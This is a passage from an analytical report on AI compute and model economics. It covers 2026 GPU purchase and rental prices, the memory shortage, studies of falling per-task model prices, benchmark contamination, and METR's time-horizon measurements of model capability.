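The choice of chips and prices also affects the results. Our World in Data includes only GPUs (graphics processors) that developers used to train major models or that makers designed for machine learning, and, unlike Somala's series, it gives poorly selling chips the same weight as bestsellers. A series based on release prices lists the H100 at $34,000, whereas Epoch's series of purchase prices lists it at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Ignoring inflation lowers the 49 percent figure to 45 percent. The periods also differ, and three years that include the switch to Blackwell chips will show faster growth than a longer period.

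### Chip prices in 2026

Nvidia raised prices by 30 percent across almost all its product lines in July 2026, according to Network World, and was reportedly preparing to charge 15 percent more for servers delivered in early 2027. The price of one workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, has risen 87 percent since its launch in March 2025, from about $8,565 to $13,250 earlier in 2026 and then $16,000 after the latest increase, according to The New Indian Express.

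A customer who pays both of the general increases pays 1.30 × 1.15, or 1.495, times the old price. If performance per dollar normally grows by 49 percent a year, the number of years of progress this cancels is

log 1.495 / log 1.49 = 1.0

At 30 percent a year, the same increases would cancel about a year and a half of progress. The shortfall against the trend is larger, because performance per dollar should also have improved while prices were rising. To return to the 49 percent trend a year later, a chip that costs 1.495 times as much would have to perform 2.2 times as well, which only a new generation of chips might achieve.

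### Rents and the Ornn figures

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips by the hour, and rents rose much more than purchase prices. Ornn, a company that matches renters with spare capacity, publishes an index based on actual transactions. Asianet Newsable and a Russian-language article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), give different increases since January 2026, although both took Ornn's data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

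| Nvidia chip | Asianet Newsable | Russian-language article |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | higher, no figure | 9% |

The Russian-language article probably mislabelled its numbers. Its lowest and highest figures, 9 and 143, also appear in Asianet Newsable, which reports that rents were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. The H100 fits this explanation well. At that rate a chip loses 12.5 percent of its value in nine months, so a rent 1.35 times its starting level is 54 percent higher than expected (1.35 / 0.875 = 1.54).

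The H200 and B200 fit less well because a comparison with a falling line should give a larger number than the plain rise, but their numbers are smaller. Perhaps a16z started those lines earlier, when the chips rented for more than in January. The figures of 160, 120 and 35 percent are safer for the change since January. However, a16z may not be a neutral source for them. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto fund led an early funding round for Ornn.

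The H200's 160 percent rise in rent cancels about 2.4 years of the trend for someone renting one (the rent is multiplied by 2.6, and log 2.6 / log 1.49 = 2.4). The H100's 35 percent rise cancels nine months. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent, although old chips are usually expected to get cheaper as better ones arrive.

The result depends heavily on the starting month. Rents fell early in the year, and at one point those for the H100 and B200 were about 23 percent below their January levels. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that Ornn's price for a B200 rose 114 percent in about six weeks, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95.

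The rental price of a chip depends as much on the type of deal as on the month. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year contracts for an H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. That spring, it also described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, several times Ornn's price for the same chip. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer, and posted prices often move only after the contract market does. Advertised rates can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29 percent above the transaction price in its title.

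By late November, rents were falling. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese report for SpaceX investors, gave Ornn's price for a B200 as $9.07 an hour, down 9 percent from its peak on 8 November. The H200 had fallen 16 percent to $6.53, and the newer B300 24 percent to $10.87. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centres, had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in early March.

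Analysts disagreed about the cuts. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research saw them as SpaceX giving small customers roughly the rates Anthropic and Google already paid, not as a price collapse. It also reports spare capacity in parts of Asia after new American restrictions on shipping AI chips, so some of that spare capacity may come from trade policy rather than weaker demand.

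### How the memory shortage raises chip prices

AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. To generate each token, the processor must read the model's parameters and its stored record of the preceding text, and it often spends more time waiting for this data than calculating. Faster processors are therefore worth buying only if they come with more and faster memory.

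HBM is made from the same silicon wafers as ordinary working memory, known as DRAM. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), HBM sells for roughly 30 percent more, so manufacturers have moved production towards it. A Samsung executive expected HBM to make up nearly 30 percent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent a year earlier. This shift leaves less ordinary memory for phones, cars and laptops, so its price rises too. AI companies also pay that higher price, because their servers use ordinary memory as well.

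Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make roughly 90 percent of the world's DRAM, so few other suppliers can make up a shortfall. SK Hynix's chairman said that building enough wafer capacity would take at least four to five years and that production would lag demand by 20 percent until at least 2030. The shortage has spread beyond AI. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* describes carmakers, medical device makers and telecoms companies asking the US government for help in June 2026.

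JP Morgan expected DRAM prices to rise fivefold between 2024 and the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were already four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year before. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM prices fell by an average of 36 percent a year, and the yearly change in log price had a standard deviation of 0.38. By their formula, a fivefold rise in two years is about four and a half standard deviations above the forecast, or more than three after allowing for correlated shocks. Either extreme years are much more common than the model assumes, or the process behind memory prices has changed.

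Memory has also become the largest part of an AI chip's production cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The ranges for these estimates are 48 to 56 percent and 60 to 67 percent if only the cost of memory is uncertain, but they overlap if all the component costs are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the increase to chips carrying more memory, which is why the increase began before the steepest price rises. When memory makes up 63 percent of component costs, doubling its price raises a chip's total component cost by 63 percent.

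But component costs are only a fraction of what Nvidia charges. A December 2025 estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, put the cost of producing a B200 at about $6,400, half of it for memory. The H100's price that year was $26,000, and a 30 percent increase on that is $7,800. The price of the memory on a B200 would have had to more than triple to account for an increase of that size.

Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group told Network World that Nvidia was probably absorbing some of its higher costs. But SemiAnalysis found that server makers had raised prices by considerably more than their component costs rose in early 2026. A seller can cut its margin within weeks if demand weakens, as SpaceX did with its rents, but memory costs will stay high until manufacturers make more memory or AI companies need less.

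### Earlier shortages

H100 rental prices have already fallen and risen again. Latent Space puts the first rates, in 2023, at about $4.70 an hour. By October 2024, the newsletter was advising most companies to rent H100s rather than buy them, because there were too many. Its article *H100 prices are melting UP* says prices bottomed out after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and rose strongly from December 2025. SemiAnalysis's series of contract prices instead reached its low in October 2025.

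As the price fell from $4.70 to $1.70 over about two and a half years, a rental dollar bought 48 percent more computing each year, almost exactly Epoch's trend. The match is partly luck, because the two prices come from different kinds of deal. At $2.74 in October 2026, an H100 still cost less to rent than in early 2023, but SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years before.

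A shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, ended faster. It was the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and it eased during 2025 as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Memory became scarce at the same time. Epoch expects cutting-edge processor wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. The four leading American chip designers in its data used only about 11 percent of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone and computer makers for more. That will become harder as their share grows.

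These episodes lasted between several months and about two years. Memory may take longer because it needs new factories and the manufacturers, having overbuilt before, are wary of building too many.

### A cycle or a lasting constraint

The argument that the interruption is temporary rests mostly on future supply. Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, calls the situation transitory, citing a trillion dollars or more of planned spending on data centres and a surge in demand that comes mainly from one use, software development. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Some production is already growing. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third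 quarters of 2026. Some experts expect much more memory to reach the market in 2029, and the head of the computer maker Acer thinks cheap Chinese memory could level prices off as early as 2027.

Micron, however, has reportedly sold 75 percent of its 2027 HBM at prices its chief executive called "much higher than 2026 prices", and he expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Samsung has sold almost 80 percent of its 2027 memory output, much of it under five-year contracts. Memory executives gain when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. Signed contracts are better evidence, though customers sign more when they expect prices to rise.

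Demand could also keep growing faster than supply for years. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's Blackwell chips, running a large model that anyone can download (Kimi K2.6), could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short prompts but only 500 million for very long ones, such as long programming sessions. They put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply was growing about 2.9-fold a year.

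If all prompts are short, demand overtakes supply in about eighteen months on the highest estimate of demand. On the lowest estimate, it takes more than four years. If every prompt were very long, demand on the highest estimate would already be eight times supply. The tenfold figure is a weak guide to demand for large models at a fixed price, because much of the growth may come from small models, which need far less computing, and because falling token prices encourage use. Epoch also reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic work (long tasks of many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. That would narrow the gap with the tenfold growth in demand but not close it.

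Evidence up to early December supports a cyclical explanation more strongly for rents than for memory prices. Rents have begun to fall even though memory remains scarce, which suggests that part of their rise was a premium for immediate access. Memory prices will probably stay high through 2027, and The New Indian Express reports that the research firm TrendForce expects tight supply for at least that long. A reasonable forecaster would therefore shift the 49 percent line a year or two later but keep its slope for now.

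A change in the trend would show in the next generation of chips. If Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems deliver the usual improvement in performance per dollar at the prices buyers actually pay, the underlying trend is intact. If two generations in a row fall short while memory takes a growing share of costs, the trend has probably slowed. Rental prices for older chips provide another test, since in an ordinary cycle they should drop once newer machines can do the same work for less. SpaceX is already offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 percent below the late-November market price.

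That offer is a single seller's guess about future rents. A futures market would combine many such guesses, and two large exchange operators, CME and ICE, plan contracts based on chip rents. CME had hoped to start on 5 October 2026, but Newcomer reported that CME had postponed the launch and that neither company yet had regulatory approval. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily rental prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible use. The separate figures should make it easier to tell a fall in rents from a change in the kind of rental.

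## Price records: models of a given ability

Few users of AI ever rent a chip. They pay a developer or a cloud company for tokens, at one price per million for the text they send (input) and a higher price for the text the model writes (output). The bill for a piece of work is therefore

cost of task = tokens used × price per token

and the two terms can move in opposite directions. Because models also improve, anyone measuring how fast AI gets cheaper must first decide what counts as the same quality. Researchers who made that choice differently have reported annual falls ranging from 7 percent to 900-fold.

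### The cheapest model that passes

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI chose scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks (standard tests). For each score, they went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat the score at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. Each price was a weighted average of the model's input and output prices, with three parts input to one part output.

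Their series for GPT-4's score on the science test GPQA Diamond looks like this:

| Cheapest model at GPT-4's score | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, from $53 to 8 cents. The actual prices on those dates were $37.50 and 12 cents, a fall of about 27-fold a year. Almost all of that fall came in the first fourteen months, and the price dropped by one cent over the next seven.

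Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Judging by Epoch's table, the slowest fall was for models matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test, from $3.25 to 12 cents in eighteen months. The fastest was for models matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and that rate is based on four prices over seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The line fitted to those four prices falls about 53-fold, and extending its slope to a full year gives the 900-fold figure.

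It also depends on a single model, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that sets the last price in that series and in eight of the other twenty. Without Phi 4, a line through the next-cheapest models in the table falls about 150-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

The study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models use many more tokens than others, so each answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

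### The cost of a finished test

Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so that going from 90 to 95 percent counts for as much as going from 50 to 68. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. If it were −2, for example, the cost would fall by a factor of e², or 7.4, each year.

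Their main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it. On that basis, the cost of a given result fell five- to tenfold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The rate was similar on a software engineering benchmark, but that estimate used only 21 prices for 19 models. When the researchers included every model, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two.

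Other estimates vary more. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and others that found the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that costs on two coding benchmarks halved roughly every two months, a 64-fold fall each year. For example, a score that cost about 60 cents a task with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B, released eighteen months later.

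The best-known recent figure comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score across models, reasoning lengths and token limits. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that the price fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell 39 to 43 percent a quarter for game puzzles (roughly 7- to 10-fold a year) and 50 to 52 percent a quarter for mathematics (roughly 16- to 19-fold a year).

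According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the "task" in the headline chart is answering one GPQA Diamond question, and the chart tracks what this costs with models that get at least 81.25 percent of the questions right. The chart shows the cost falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but the measurements begin in 2023 and the earlier part is extrapolated.

Epoch AI announced the finding in September 2026 with a headline claiming that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a fall of 13 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, the line for AI prices is 18 times as steep. The comparison uses less than four years of AI prices and 33 years of battery prices, so it shows that AI has had an exceptional start but is much weaker evidence about the next thirty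 years.

### Pricing the whole market

All these studies describe a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Statistical agencies need a broader index of what the whole market charges. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built several such indexes from 21,024 list prices and compared them.

A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. Developers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale, so this index fell only 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The index misses most of what buyers gain. If a new model is released at the same price as an old one but is twice as capable, the index does not change.

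A hedonic index corrects for this by estimating how price depends on quality. Zhu's regression is

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ

where θ is a model's capability, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, β is how much log price rises with each unit of capability, and δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. This index fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average list price of the models on sale actually rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from their growing capability.

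Half of the price decline came in February and September 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026, so the 40 percent rate describes 2025. The central estimate for those months of 2026 is a rise of 5 percent, with an interval from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise.

Zhu's first version showed prices falling faster, by about 52 percent a year, because its data ran to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages and the earlier prices came from archived ones, and the apparent drop in August reflected this change of source. The data in the November 2026 version end in July.

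It also withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The three resulting series differ in direction, and none shows a statistically clear change. This does not contradict Emberson and Roodman, since the data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in their study.

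### Why the answers differ

| Study | Price measured | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Cheapest token price at a given score | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest cost of an answer at a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
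| Zhu, hedonic index | List price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, matched models | List price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.1-fold (7%) |

The age of an ability explains much of the spread. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of matching a record score fell about 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32 percent a quarter after two years (less than 5-fold a year). Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. One explanation is that the first seller of a new ability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Studies of new records will therefore find much faster falls than studies of old abilities, and a single rate such as 13-fold a year will understate the fall in the first year and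 overstate it in the third.

Tracking the cheapest model instead of the whole market makes less difference than one might expect. When Zhu tracked only the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, it fell 37 percent a year. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57 percent a year, or 2.3-fold, though the capability scores are uncertain enough that the fall could be anywhere from about 1.2- to 4.3-fold. Both rates are far below 13-fold, even though the method is similar to Epoch's. Several models already had these abilities at the start, and the period includes the flat months of 2026.

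Zhu's prices are also per token, and the number of tokens a task needs has been changing quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27 percent of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell roughly threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate, even though each token cost nearly three times as much. Token prices can also overstate the fall in cost. When reasoning models first appeared, some had low token prices but used so many tokens that the total cost was higher.

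Zhu's main index gives every listing the same weight, including those that hardly anyone uses. A simpler version of the index, limited to 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, fell about 7-fold. When the models were weighted by tokens used, it fell about 22-fold. The intervals are wide (3- to 16-fold and 5- to 58-fold) and the sample covers a single marketplace, but the gap with the other studies largely disappears for the models that people were using.

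All the studies use list prices rather than what large customers pay. List prices leave out discounts for bulk contracts, for work that can wait, and for text that the seller has already processed and stored. The prices buyers paid fell faster than the studies estimate if those discounts have grown, and more slowly if sellers withdrew them when chips became scarce.

### Contaminated tests

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. In a cheapest-model study, a small model trained on the questions can reach the required score early and at a very low price, which makes the fall in price look too steep. Developers can also tune models for well-known tests without copying the questions. Emberson and Roodman call this "benchmark-maxxing", and Hindustan Times reports that it cannot by itself explain their result.

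Zhu tested for contamination by checking whether newer models did better on benchmarks than their general capability would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested showed differences between models released in different years. Contamination would produce such differences, but other changes in newer models might too.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the estimated rate of price decline. The main estimate fell from 40 to 29 percent a year, and its interval now includes zero. Estimates from two other ways of handling errors in the capability scores fell from 53 and 59 percent to 30 and 32 percent. A price index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, so two sets of benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still give rates of price decline that differ by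 almost half.

### A $50,000 job

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from the token-price study that any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap if the trends hold. How cheap depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose a company pays $50,000 in model fees for a large job, such as checking all its old contracts, and wants to know what the same job will cost in two years.

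| Annual fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $3,846 | $296 |
| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 |
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 40 percent | $30,000 | $18,000 |

The highest of the two-year figures is 61 times the lowest. Zhu's interval alone runs from about $8,400 to $40,000. A company that kept using the same model would save little, since with prices falling 7 percent a year the job would still cost about $43,000 after two years.

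The faster rates suit a company if only the newest models can do its job today and it is willing to test and adopt new models as they appear. If models have been able to do the job for two years, most of the easy savings have probably gone, and even the fivefold rate may be optimistic. All the rates above 40 percent in the table come from tests with short, checkable answers. Nobody has measured the price of a fixed quality of contract review over several years, so applying these rates to it assumes that long, messy work gets cheaper as fast as exam questions do.

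### Chips, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms on falling prices. Any company can host an open-weight model, so its sellers compete and cannot charge much more than their costs. The researchers therefore treated the decline in open-weight prices as mostly technical, and attributed any faster decline in closed-model prices to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the trend in chip price-performance, which left a factor of about three a year for algorithms. Algorithms here include better training data, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and designs that use only part of the model for each token.

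If chips lower prices by a factor of 1.3 a year, as in Epoch's 2025 forecast, chips and algorithms together lower them by a factor of 3.9. Competition would then have to supply a further factor of between 1.3 and 2.6 to bring the total to five- or tenfold. Mid-scoring closed models also had a sudden price drop that open models did not match, which suggests that competition had some effect. Competition can lower prices this way only until sellers have no profit margin left to cut.

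The estimate for chips is the weakest part of the calculation because it counts only arithmetic speed, not memory or the connections between chips. In Epoch AI's figures for 2026, capacity for agentic work grew faster than arithmetic capacity. If hardware improved in the same way in 2024 and 2025, some of the gain attributed to algorithms came from better hardware. Chip rents rose in 2026, so sellers who rented at the new rates could cut prices only through better algorithms or thinner margins.

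### How fast algorithms improve

Gundlach's threefold figure is for running models, while most other estimates are for training them. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the training computation needed to predict text equally well fell by about a factor of three a year. Epoch AI later estimated a decline of about sixfold a year, with a wide range. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher numbers. It groups models into tiers of performance and measures how quickly the least computation needed to reach each tier falls. The median decline is 16-fold a year, but a few tiers with very steep declines raise the mean to nearly 60-fold.

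These studies measure different things. Models can improve steadily at predicting text but suddenly at mathematics, if developers have started training them specifically for mathematics. Catching up is also easier than leading, because the second developer knows that the result is possible and can train on the leader's output. Benchmark contamination also makes the later, smaller models in a tier look more efficient than they are.

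Missing data can also make the decline look steeper. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used, so the MIRI researcher had to leave out models such as OpenAI's o1. o1 would have been the first model in the same tier as xAI's Grok 3 and may well have needed less computation. If so, starting the tier with Grok 3 makes every later model look like a bigger advance.

A factor of three is the safest choice for forecasting the cost of running a model of a given ability, because it is based on the prices of running such models. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a separate study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. The higher figures are more relevant to how soon a smaller developer can match today's leaders, but they are much less certain.

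The disagreement affects forecasts of AI progress as well as prices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or researchers. This acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The rate of efficiency gains accounted for more of the uncertainty than any other input, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

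### List prices in 2026

The largest price cuts of 2026 came with new models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Its output price is a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Haiku 4.5 a year earlier. A week before Haiku 5.5 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented Sol as close in quality to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from early September, at a much lower price. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the same prices as Sol.

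Zhu's data end before these releases. In 2025 the index fell mainly when cheap, capable models arrived, so it may show another drop in autumn 2026. That depends on how good the new models are, and at launch the evidence about Sol was mostly OpenAI's own description.

Prices rose mainly at the top of the range. *Commodifying thinking* gives the price of Claude Fable as $50 per million output tokens, twice what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model of late 2025. Developers rarely raised the price of a model already on sale. Zhu's matched-model index moved by only 0.3 percent between January and July 2026, although chip rents climbed steeply in the spring. Some increases do not appear on price lists. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reduced some usage limits on its subscriptions, which raises the price per token for anyone who had used the full allowance.

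Even $50 is less than the $60 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4's output in 2023. The cost of using the best models has risen mostly because they use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. At the lower rate, a company that always used the best model for its $50,000 job would pay $450,000 after two years. Ord asks whether the same is true of long tasks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

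Some of the progress in test scores therefore came from spending more on each answer. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores improved, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the test held constant. This reduced the measured rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by much less on competition mathematics and software engineering. Developers had perhaps improved those skills through extra training, which does not make each answer more expensive.

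In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a 2025 talk, Cottier pointed out that reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while the price of any given result falls quickly. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its o3 model's best result on one reasoning benchmark. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities on a small budget may miss one that the model already shows at that level of spending, and that many more people will be able to afford a year or two later.

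## Capability measurements: what models can do and what it costs

Price studies track the cost of something models can already do. To forecast when models will be able to do work they cannot yet do, a forecaster needs a scale that does not stop at 100 percent. The most widely used is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It describes how hard the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

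### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between formats, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster.

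They then paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic check marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

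P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half for any value of β.

The choice of 50 percent greatly affects the result. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86, and the same curve puts the 95 percent horizon about 30 times below the 50 percent one. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then be 95 percent reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers a different curve, in which success halves with every fixed addition to a task's length. That curve gives about 70 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure reliability that high,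 so estimates of the 95 percent horizon depend on which curve is assumed.

A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the failures.

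The last step is to fit an exponential trend line to the horizons by release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model. If they picked unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon would be too short, but the slope would hardly change.

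### Three doubling times from one series

| Doubling time | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 228 |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 228 |

The two faster rates come from Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged test that METR (2026) released in January. Reports that horizons double every four months, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), are much closer to the trend since 2023 than to the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

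The new version changed both the tasks and the period. With the old tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time is still 196 days.

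Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to be cautious about the faster trend lines. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for models by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so any trend line that starts in those years overstates how fast models improved.

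Growth was fast beyond the flat stretch too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, so the horizon doubled every 113 days. Starting instead from o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes in April, the doubling time is 158 days. With so few models the rate is uncertain, but both doubling times are well below 207 days.

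Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ. The trend could still be distorted if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and METR has not released the data needed to test for this.

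### From 16 hours to a month

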